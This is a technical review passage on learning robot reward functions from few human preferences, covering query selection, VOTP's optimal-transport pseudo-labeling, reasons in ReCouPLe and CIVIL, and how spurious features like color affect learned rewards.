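Choosing comparisons on which several trained encoders disagree helps only if the encoders make different mistakes. If they share the same pretrained layers and color is the easiest feature to use, they may all rely on color. Hirota and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety among their reward models limited this kind of selection in their tests. One safeguard is to choose some queries at random. If 20 of 100 queries are random and 5% of pairs would expose the mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the random queries exposes it.

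Information gain also relies on a model of what people find easy. In the Bradley-Terry model, a choice is hard only if the rewards are close, but a pair can also be hard to compare because many things differ at once. Bobu and colleagues suspect this happens with similarity queries. They noticed that response times varied from query to query and suggest using them to judge how far to trust each answer. Bıyık and colleagues account for difficulty by subtracting a penalty from each query's information gain. One version of the penalty favors pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which should make it easier to see what the question is about.

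### Staging new scenes

Bıyık and colleagues' robot stops asking when no query would be informative enough to justify asking it. This saves people from pointless questions, but the robot stops whether it has learned the right reward or has only run out of informative pairs in its pool. If the shape and color encoders predict the same answer for every pair in the pool, the expected information gain is zero for all of them and the robot stops, even though it may be relying on color.

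Someone then has to stage a new scene, such as one with a green rectangle and a red cube, and record the arm pushing each object. Computing new movements, as Sadigh and colleagues do, wouldn't be enough if all the objects kept their colors. Changing the colors is easy in a simulator, but with a physical arm someone has to find or paint the objects and run the robot again.

Assigning colors at random in the new scenes makes shape conflict with the old color rule in about half of the pairs that contrast a rectangle with a cube of another color. Random queries then do almost as well as selected ones. Selection is more useful when recordings already exist and can't be changed.

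A comparison that pits shape against color can rule out an encoder that uses only color, but a reward that depends mostly on shape and slightly on color would still pass. Suppose red adds an unwanted 0.3 to the learned reward. For two videos that differ only in color, the learned reward implies that the person will choose red 57% of the time, while a person who doesn't care about color would choose it 50% of the time. If the robot initially considers these two possibilities equally likely, one answer provides about 0.004 bits of information about which is true. Distinguishing them reliably would take hundreds of answers to a question about which the person has no opinion. If the person has already said that color doesn't matter, it takes much less effort to recolor the blocks and check whether the reward changes.

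## Spreading ten labels over unlabeled video

While active selection is meant to get more from each question, pseudo-labeling uses the existing answers to infer which clip a person would prefer in pairs that nobody has judged. The algorithm then trains the reward on these pseudo-labels along with the real ones. Robots record plenty of unlabeled video, so the extra labels take almost no human time.

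*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) takes its pseudo-labels from the reward model itself. Once the model has been trained on some real answers, it predicts the preferred clip in new pairs, and SURF keeps only predictions with a confidence above 99% or 99.9%. With a few hundred scripted answers, this raised success on a hard manipulation task from about 50% to nearly 100%. With far fewer answers, though, a reward model can make wrong predictions with high confidence, and training on them reinforces the mistakes.

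*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) presents VOTP (Video-based Optimal Transport Preference), which gets its pseudo-labels from a pretrained video model instead. VOTP uses optimal transport to carry preferences from labeled to unlabeled clips of the same task. *PEARL* (2023) had already used optimal transport to carry preferences from one task to another.

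### Four labeled clips and two unlabeled ones

VOTP passes each clip through S3D, a video network with 31 million weights, to get one embedding for the whole clip. It then uses optimal transport to match clips to other clips, whereas RAPL uses it to match the frames of two videos. Because S3D processes a clip's frames together, the embedding can also reflect their order, which RAPL's matching ignores.

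The labeled clips have equal weights that sum to 1, and so do the unlabeled clips. As in RAPL, the algorithm looks for the closest overall match between the two sets and smooths it, so a labeled clip's weight usually spreads across several unlabeled ones.

Suppose a person has preferred clip A to B and clip C to D, and we want a label for two new clips, U and V. Each labeled clip has a weight of 0.25, and each new clip has to receive 0.5. The matching might come out like this:

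| Labeled clip | Content | Weight matched to U | Weight matched to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred to B | the drawer opens fully | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | the arm misses the handle | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C, preferred to D | the drawer opens halfway | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| D | the arm touches the handle but the drawer stays shut | 0.10 | 0.15 |

VOTP then computes a score:

$$S = \sum_i \sum_j R_{ij}\,(\mu_{iU}\,\mu_{jV} - \mu_{iV}\,\mu_{jU})$$

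Here $\mu_{iU}$ is the weight that labeled clip $i$ sends to U. $R_{ij}$ is −1 if the person preferred $i$ to $j$, 1 if they preferred $j$ to $i$, and 0 if they didn't compare the two. A negative score favors U and a positive one favors V.

The comparison of A and B contributes −(0.20 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 0.05) = −0.0375. The sum counts it twice, once in each order, for a total of −0.075. The comparison of C and D contributes −(0.15 × 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.10) = −0.0125, which is also counted twice, for a total of −0.025. The score is therefore −0.1. With two labeled pairs, the score must lie between −0.25 and 0.25, so VOTP divides it by 0.25 to get −0.4 and labels U "preferred".

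VOTP discards pairs whose scores are too close to zero. In the simulated manipulation tasks, the threshold ranged from 0.35 to 0.45, so this pair would pass the lowest but not the highest.

The calculation simplifies because VOTP labels only two new clips at a time. A sends 80% of its weight to U and B sends 20% of its weight there, a difference of 0.6. C sends 60% to U and D sends 40%, a difference of 0.2. The average of the two differences is 0.4, which is the size of the score. Each human answer works like a vote that counts for more when its two clips differ more in how they match the new clips.

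### Ten labels in simulation

The researchers tested VOTP on four sets of recordings of walking and hopping robots and four of a simulated arm. For each set, they used ten labeled pairs and sampled unlabeled pairs, 10,000 for the walking and hopping robots and 50,000 for the arm. At seven seconds per pair, labeling ten pairs would take a person just over a minute, and labeling 50,000 would take about 97 hours. The robots trained on the recordings and the learned reward, without further practice.

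The table shows average scores for locomotion and average success rates for manipulation.

| Reward used for training | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 50.4 | 51.4% |
| Learned from 10 labels | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| Learned from 10 labels and SURF's pseudo-labels | 60.7 | 49.0% |
| Learned from 10 labels and VOTP's pseudo-labels | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

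On manipulation, a reward learned from ten labels alone was worse than no reward. With a reward of zero everywhere, the robot more or less imitates its recordings, while a bad reward steers it away from them. VOTP brought both averages close to those with the true reward. But on manipulation it was only slightly ahead of the best alternative, LiRE, which arranges clips in ranked lists and reached 64.0% with the same number of labels.

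The researchers also varied the number of labels. Without pseudo-labels, the baseline needed roughly 50 to 100 labels on locomotion and about 1,000 on manipulation to match training on the true reward. VOTP needed fewer labels than the baselines on every task tested except one walking task. With ten labels, it succeeded 84.0% of the time on the arm's door-opening task, compared with 79.2% for training on the true reward.

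On one hopping dataset, none of the methods compared worked with scripted labels, even a large number of them, so the researchers used human labels. With ten human labels, the baseline scored 36.5 and VOTP scored 91.1. SURF scored only 9.3, probably because its reward model was learning from its own errors.

The researchers checked VOTP's pseudo-labels against the script on seven tasks. On six of them, 90% to 99% of the labels were correct, but on the seventh, sweeping an object into a hole, only 67% were. The arm still succeeded at sweeping 57.6% of the time, about as often as with scripted labels for every pair (59.0%), so success on that task is a poor guide to label quality.

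Models can extend other kinds of human judgment to unlabeled recordings in the same way. In *ARM* (2026), people mark whether a robot is making progress, standing still or going backwards, and a model trained on their answers labels the remaining recordings. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a network to recognize how a robot carried out a task, such as where it grasped an object, and the network labeled demonstrations with 96.4% accuracy. After training on these labels, robots followed the requested preference 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

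### Five and ten labels on a real arm

The VOTP researchers also trained a physical Sawyer arm to lift a banana from a plate and to open a drawer. They recorded 40 to 50 attempts per task by remote control, about half of them successful. A person then compared five pairs of clips for the banana and ten for the drawer, and VOTP added pseudo-labels from 2,000 and 3,000 unlabeled pairs, respectively.

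| Training | Human labels | Banana | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Human labels only | 5 and 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Human labels and VOTP's pseudo-labels | 5 and 10 | 80% | 70% |

Each figure comes from ten trials. Over both tasks, there were 15 successes in 20 trials with VOTP, compared with 10 in 20 with the human labels alone. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The rewards offer some further evidence. During a failed attempt at the banana task, the reward learned from human labels alone stayed high, while VOTP's reward clearly separated the failed attempt from a successful one.

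Unlike the simulated robots, this arm relied partly on visual input. Its controller received 512 numbers from the video model and nine describing the arm's position and movement. But the researchers varied only the starting positions of the banana and the drawer handle, so these trials don't show whether the arm would work with a new tablecloth or a drawer of another color.

### New lighting and backgrounds

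The researchers did test visual distractors in simulation, on two of the manipulation tasks. They changed the appearance of the unlabeled clips but kept the ten labeled pairs the same. Some clips had different lighting, some had new textures on the tabletop and floor, and some had a video playing in the background. The table shows how often the arm succeeded after training on the resulting pseudo-labels.

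| Change to the unlabeled clips | Door | Drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| Position and direction of the light | 88.8% | 74.4% | 81.6% |
| Ambient and diffuse light | 79.2% | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Table and floor textures | 76.8% | 72.0% | 74.4% |
| Background video, easy version | 79.2% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Background video, hard version | 80.4% | 68.8% | 74.6% |

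With only five training runs per task, chance could easily explain differences of this size. The pseudo-labels must have stayed useful, since the average was about 60% with a reward of zero everywhere and 36% with ten labels alone.

The test covers only the labeling step. In simulation, both the reward and the controller used positions and other state variables instead of images, so a distractor could do harm only by making the pseudo-labels less accurate. We can't infer that a reward computed from images would be equally robust.

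The result also doesn't show that S3D ignores backgrounds, because the matching can cancel their effect. Suppose a new background moves clip U farther from all four labeled clips by the same distance, 3. Every plan has to give U a weight of 0.5, so every plan's total weighted distance grows by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The same plan still has the smallest total, and the pseudo-label doesn't change. This could well have happened in the test, because all the labeled clips kept their original appearance. If the labeled clips had different backgrounds, the distances would change by different amounts and the effect wouldn't cancel.

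Chapin, Machado and colleagues found that robots were much less robust when they acted from images. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026), they trained controllers on top of frozen pretrained encoders, using tasks from the same simulator, MetaWorld. With four standard encoders, the robots succeeded more than 60% of the time in familiar scenes, but between 0% and 28% of the time with new textures. Two encoders that divide the scene into separate objects did better with new textures, at 36% and 48%.

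### What a video model learns to ignore

Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, trained S3D on more than 100 million short clips from instructional YouTube videos, each paired with the words spoken in it. Training moves a clip's embedding toward that of its own narration and away from those of other clips' narrations. In about half of the pairs, the words don't match what the clip shows, because people often describe a step before or after doing it. The method therefore accepts a match with any of several sentences spoken around the same time.

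This kind of training can teach an encoder to ignore some distractors without any human comparisons. A clip of someone sanding wood should match the words "sanding down" whether the light comes from the left or the right. Over millions of videos, the direction of the light is a poor predictor of the words, so representing it does little to help the encoder match clips to words.

It is less clear whether the encoder learns to ignore backgrounds. A kitchen makes words about cooking more likely, so an encoder that recognizes kitchens will match more narrations correctly. In *RoboCLIP*, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used S3D to compute robot rewards and hypothesized that varied training videos make such models insensitive to lighting and backgrounds.

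Research on other models gives reason to doubt it. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested models on videos of a person doing one thing in a place that suggests another, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court. CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, named the person's action 4% of the time and the action suggested by the background 15% of the time. Showing a video-language model more frames reduced its reliance on the background, but using a larger model didn't reduce background errors. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) reports that action recognition models rely too much on backgrounds and objects and too little on movement.

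### Whether color matters to this person

Pretraining can't determine whether a particular person cares about color. One person may want the robot to close any drawer, and another only the green one. The instructions that Sontakke and colleagues gave S3D included "robot closing green drawer" and "robot pushing red button". An encoder that discarded color would be less useful for such instructions, but if it keeps color, color can affect the pseudo-labels.

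For example, an encoder might represent each clip as two numbers. The first is 1 if the drawer opens and 0 if it stays shut. The second is 2 if the drawer is red and 0 if it is green, so the encoder responds twice as strongly to color as to opening. The person preferred two clips of a red drawer opening, (1, 2), and rejected two clips of a green drawer staying shut, (0, 0). The new clips show a red drawer that stays shut, (0, 2), and a green one that opens, (1, 0).

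The preferred clips are at distance 1 from the shut red drawer and 2 from the open green one. The rejected clips are at distance 2 from the shut red drawer and 1 from the open green one. The plan with the smallest total distance matches the preferred clips to the shut drawer, so VOTP labels the failure as the better clip. Without smoothing, the score has its maximum size of 1, so no threshold would remove this label.

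Such coincidences are common among ten labels. If each clip shows a red or green drawer at random, about five of the ten pairs will differ in color. Even if the person ignores color, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the preferred clips in all five pairs show the same color, and a 3 in 8 chance that at least four do. VOTP could then repeat the coincidence across 50,000 pairs, and a reward that used images would have thousands of consistent examples favoring that color. The researchers warn that biases in the video model may carry over to the reward and the robot's behavior, and they advise careful evaluation before any safety-critical use.

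Making the encoder ignore all color would create the opposite problem. In one simulated kitchen task built by Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, a green stove light means that the robot should take the pot off the stove, and a red one means that it should put butter in the pot. A system trained with random colors over the whole image succeeded in 25% of trials with the green light and 19% with the red. Qi and Yang's own system randomized colors only on selected objects, and it succeeded in 88% and 71%. (It also used a different encoder, which may account for some of the gain.)

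Qi and Yang tested directly whether their encoder ignored color, by recoloring the task objects and changing nothing else. Across five tasks, the recoloring changed their encoder's output 5.5 to 93 times less than it changed the output of a standard encoder trained without random colors. They needed no preference comparisons, but someone had to choose the objects whose color didn't matter.

Another option is to keep color in a separate part of the embedding. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) noted that training an image encoder to ignore color or rotation helps with some tasks and harms others. When they trained a standard encoder to ignore rotation, a classifier built on it identified an image's rotation 43% of the time, compared with 61% without that training. They then trained several embeddings at once, each sensitive to one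 kind of change and insensitive to the others, and accuracy reached 65%. With an encoder like that, a robot would only have to learn whether to use the part that responds to color, which might take a few comparisons. Xiao and colleagues tested this on image classification, not on human preferences.

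## Asking people for reasons or relevant features

A robot could ask someone whether they care about color instead of inferring it from comparisons. Identifying which four of 32 features matter takes at least 16 comparisons, but people can often name those features in one sentence. On this view, the robot should use comparisons only to learn how much the relevant features count, not to rule out irrelevant ones.

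### Reasons as directions in the embedding

Hwang and colleagues, who ran the color-swap tests, designed a method called ReCouPLe for comparisons that come with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$ and the task description into another list $\theta$. A trained encoder turns each movement into a list $\phi$ of the same length, and the movement's reward is $\phi \cdot \theta$.

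ReCouPLe splits each movement's embedding into a part along the reason's direction and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes its own share of the reward. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the share from $\phi_{\parallel}$ alone, so the stated reason has to account for the choice. The stricter of its two versions also adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two movements' rewards from $\phi_{\perp}$. The looser version only encourages the reason's share of the difference to exceed the remainder's. (Another term stops the reason's share from taking over the whole reward.)

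Suppose each list has two numbers, with (1, 0) for the reason and (0.8, 0.6) for the task description. The person prefers movement A, at (2, 1), to movement B, at (1, −1). Along the reason's direction, A's reward is 1.6 and B's is 0.8. The remainder adds 0.6 to A's reward and subtracts 0.6 from B's. Ordinary training would use A's full lead of 2.0 and predict this choice with a probability of 0.88, leaving little error to correct. ReCouPLe uses only the lead of 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69, and its strict version adds a penalty of 1.2² = 1.44 for the remaining lead of 1.2.

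The split alone doesn't separate size from color. The language model learned from text, so at first the word "larger" isn't connected to anything in an image. If the larger cube were always red, the encoder could represent redness along the reason's direction and still satisfy every part of the training rule. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, all four tasks had the same reason, but the larger cube was red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the pushing and placing tasks. An encoder that treated redness as size would have failed in half the tasks. All the results with reasons come from training on at least two tasks, so they depend partly on this variation in color.

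### Accuracy after the color swap

With camera images, Hwang and colleagues used 500 comparisons per task. The table shows how often the learned reward agreed with the correct preference after they swapped the cubes' colors.

| Training | Picking, trained on two tasks | Pushing, trained on two tasks | Picking, trained on four tasks | Pushing, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 16.7% | 67.3% | 53.3% | 86.7% |
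| Reasons as an extra training signal | 29.0% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 96.7% |
| ReCouPLe, loose version | 43.3% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 70.7% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 100% |

Reasons helped a great deal, but so did adding tasks. Without reasons, going from two tasks to four raised accuracy on picking from 16.7% to 53.3%, though it also doubled the total number of comparisons.

The paper's summary reports that ReCouPLe makes reward accuracy up to 1.5 times as high. This matches the picking task with state inputs, where accuracy after the swap was 82% with ReCouPLe and 54% with a reward trained only on that task's comparisons. Most of the benefit came from the penalty on the remainder. Without the penalty, average accuracy on the two state-based tasks fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71% from training on comparisons alone.

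The summary also reports up to twice the policy performance on a new task. The researchers trained a reward on three tasks with 2,000 comparisons each, then used it to train a robot on a fourth task that had no labels. On that task, the strict version's reward matched 66.3% of preferences, while a reward trained only on comparisons matched 54.7%. Guessing would match 50%, so a reward can be quite inaccurate and still help a robot learn.

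### How many comparisons a reason replaces

The two-task experiment with state inputs also varied the number of comparisons. These are the accuracies of the strict version of ReCouPLe after the color swap.

| Comparisons per task | Picking, no reasons | Picking, with reasons | Placing, no reasons | Placing, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| 500 | 62.7% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 84.7% |
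| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 92.0% |

On the picking task, 200 comparisons with reasons did slightly better than 2,000 without, and on the placing task they did slightly worse. At seven seconds per comparison, each reason would have to add 63 seconds for the two sets to take the same total time.

A script, rather than a person, supplied all of these reasons. In the cube tasks, it attached the same sentence to every comparison. In the other tasks, it chose from a list of prewritten sentences, favoring those that described the preferred movement's largest advantages. A human teacher might give vaguer or incorrect reasons.

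The fixed sentence also makes the method look more demanding than it is, because a person could say it once and let the software attach it to every comparison. Accuracy on picking was 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason and 82.0% when all of them did. Replacing the sentence with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy to 86.7%, so the method doesn't depend on exact wording.

### Marking objects during a demonstration

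In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues collected people's explanations alongside demonstrations instead of comparisons. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, steers the robot arm through the task and describes it aloud, for example "pick up the cup". A segmentation model finds the marked or named objects in each camera image and draws boxes around them, and the software blacks out everything outside the boxes.

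Training has two stages. First, an encoder $f$ and the robot's controller learn to imitate the teacher from the masked images $y'$, and part of the encoder's output has to match the markers' positions. Then a second encoder $c$ learns to produce the same features from the full images $y$, by minimizing

$$\lVert f(y') - c(y) \rVert^2$$

(Both encoders also receive the arm's joint positions.) After training, the robot needs no markers, speech or segmentation.

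The second stage trains the encoder almost directly to ignore irrelevant features, because clutter outside the boxes shouldn't change the encoder's output. But a mask that keeps a block's shape also keeps its color, so it can't separate the two.

Dai and colleagues trained CIVIL on a real robot arm in scenes with deliberate coincidences. In a cooking task, for example, a tomato can was always present when the robot stirred vegetables, and a sauce bottle was always present when it scooped meat. The researchers removed these coincidences at test time. After 20 demonstrations per task, or ten for pressing a button, CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than two alternatives that also used information about the relevant objects.

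In the user study, ten students taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each taught for five minutes with markers and speech and five minutes without. The session with markers included the time to attach them, which was less than 15 seconds. Each student gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech (roughly 33 seconds each) and 11 without (roughly 27 seconds each). The researchers pooled the data and trained each robot on a sample worth seven minutes of teaching. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests and ordinary imitation in about 40%. With 27 tests each, the difference is about three standard errors if the tests were independent.

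This comparison is fair because both methods had the same teaching time. It doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring irrelevant features, though, because the markers also gave the robot exact positions. CIVIL failed to pick up the cup in 15% of tests and ordinary imitation in 48%, and Dai and colleagues credit the markers for the added precision. Eight of the ten students had also interacted with robots before.

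The paper also argues that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of features the encoder outputs, but in its own model the growth is only linear. This is because the variance of each learned weight is proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ examples, however many features there are. The number of comparisons needed also grows linearly when every feature may matter.

### Adding a question about features

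The idea of asking for reasons alongside comparisons is older. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two simulated drives they preferred and which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible. Their model gives the probability of naming feature $f$ as

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f \Delta_f}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i \Delta_i}}$$

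Here $\theta_f$ is the feature's weight in the person's reward, $\Delta_f$ is how much the two drives differ in it, and $\beta$ controls how reliably people name the most important one. Suppose speed has a weight of 0.8 and distance 0.3, and the drives differ by 1 in speed and 3 in distance. With $\beta$ at 2.5, the person names distance 56% of the time, although speed has the larger weight. Naming one feature therefore doesn't imply that the others are irrelevant.

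In simulations with up to 40 queries, the robot learned faster when it also asked about features, whether the simulated answers were perfect or noisy. Ten people then answered 20 queries of each type, and the researchers trained two driving styles on each person's answers. In ten new traffic situations, participants chose the style learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

The extra question may also improve the comparisons. Basu and colleagues used a pilot with a few users to estimate how reliably people chose the better drive. Their estimates imply that when two drives' rewards differ by 0.5, people choose correctly 69% of the time with comparisons alone and 94% with feature questions. The difference may be partly because the algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge.

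*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treated every feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. People compared mushrooms with six features. If someone prefers one mushroom and mentions only its color, the algorithm can swap the other five features between the two mushrooms in any combination and keep the label. When the mushrooms differ in all five, one answer becomes 2⁵ = 32 labeled pairs. If the person mentions three features, it becomes eight. The method helped most when few features mattered.

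Swapping adds variation that the original comparisons may lack, but with robot videos someone would have to recolor the objects or re-render the scene.

### Time per answer

If a person also names one of seven features, a comparison has 14 possible answers and provides at most 3.8 bits of information instead of one. By this measure, asking for the feature is worthwhile unless it makes the query take nearly four times as long. Basu and colleagues gave both methods the same number of queries rather than the same amount of time, so their results may overstate the advantage of asking for features.

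Peng and colleagues recorded time in a study where three groups of 12 people answered 30 queries each. People who described what mattered were neither significantly slower nor significantly more frustrated than people who only compared mushrooms, though with such small groups the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in time. People who had to give a preference on every feature took longer and found it harder. Hirota and colleagues found that comments on one movement took less time than comparisons, which also suggests that giving feedback in words needn't be slow.

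Comparisons can become faster too. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface that lets people judge groups of movements together. People gave 86.7% more preferences with it in 21 minutes than they did with ordinary pairs in the same time. The same improvement would cut a seven-second comparison to less than four seconds. *Beyond Labels* (2026) accounts for such differences by measuring how many seconds each query takes, and found that the time to rank or select items rises roughly linearly with the number of items.

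### Whether people know their reasons

People may not know what drives their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people's explanations of their own behavior are largely guesses made afterwards. This can happen with preference labels too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pieces of AI-written text, and in 200 trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen text for the rejected one. Some participants didn't notice and gave reasons that fitted the text they had rejected.

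People do much better when the features are clearly visible. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or movies described by nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies, with wide variation between people. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, so participants weren't only inferring their reasons from their own behavior.

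About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is some support for the assumption that few features matter. But those participants saw the attributes listed on the screen, unlike people watching a robot video. A person may prefer a smooth movement without being able to say what made it look smooth.

A robot can accept "I don't know" as an answer. In one of Basu and colleagues' simulations with noisy answers, letting people skip the feature question raised the probability the robot assigned to rewards close to the true one from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 queries. But learning got worse when the algorithm tried to predict which questions people would skip.

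Stated reasons may also correct a consistent bias in people's choices, which more comparisons would reinforce. If someone favors red blocks but gives a reason unrelated to color, ReCouPLe's strict penalty would discourage rewarding red. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this, because their scripted labeler had no such bias.

### Finding the named feature in an image

A robot also has to connect the words to something in its camera image. Basu and colleagues avoided this step by using features that already had names and formulas, and they list the need for interpretable features as a limitation. The 32 numbers in RAPL's embedding have no names, so nobody could say which of them mattered. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the robot could match descriptions to the right features, which they call challenging in practice.

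CIVIL connects what people say to the image through objects, which are easier to find than properties such as shape. In the user study, the software matched each spoken phrase to a prepared list of the objects on the table, so that "black Keurig" became "black coffee maker". An object missing from the list would have been a problem. Segmentation can also fail when the robot is moving. In the real-arm tests, one of the alternatives to CIVIL relied on segmentation during the task, and the segmentation often lost objects when the gripper touched them. That method succeeded less than 15% of the time, though the researchers also blame irrelevant information in its other features.

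For a property like color, the software could instead use the person's statement to choose which objects to recolor during training, as in Qi and Yang's work, but it would still have to find those objects.

### Features people forget to mention

An incomplete reason can do more harm than no reason. If someone forgets to mention a relevant feature, Peng and colleagues' swapping creates new pairs that train the reward to ignore that feature. ReCouPLe's strict version has a similar weakness, since it penalizes any reward difference that the stated reason doesn't explain. In a test where preferences had several possible reasons and the background color was misleading, the loose version was 79% and 90% accurate on two tasks, while the strict version was 71% and 76% accurate. Dai and colleagues warn that teachers may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one.

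Peng and colleagues' user study couldn't show how often people forget, because the researchers gave participants the reward function and trained them to calculate scores from it.

One remedy is for the robot to look for gaps in a person's demonstrations and ask about them, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). For example, a cup's angle may vary little between demonstrations because the person carefully keeps it upright, while its distance from a laptop varies widely. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to attend to it. The demonstrations can't distinguish these cases, so the robot says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind.

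*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features and starts over on the neglected ones. A language model uses the task description to identify features that are probably irrelevant, and their weights start near zero. Together, these steps improved the learned reward by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, in simulated scenes with four relevant features and four distractors. Setting the irrelevant weights near zero without the other steps gave a smaller improvement. Using the language model required no answers from the person, but it did require a list of named features, and the model can be wrong about which ones are irrelevant.

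Twelve people answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions. Both the better starting point and naming the neglected feature before each comparison significantly improved the learned reward, and naming the feature also reduced people's workload. The researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, so the robot made no mistakes about what to ask.

When people focus on one feature, they stop showing how it should be balanced against the others. In simulations where every question directed attention to the one neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few comparisons and then got worse. Some participants noticed the problem too, and one was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest asking broader questions as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't yet tested when to do so.
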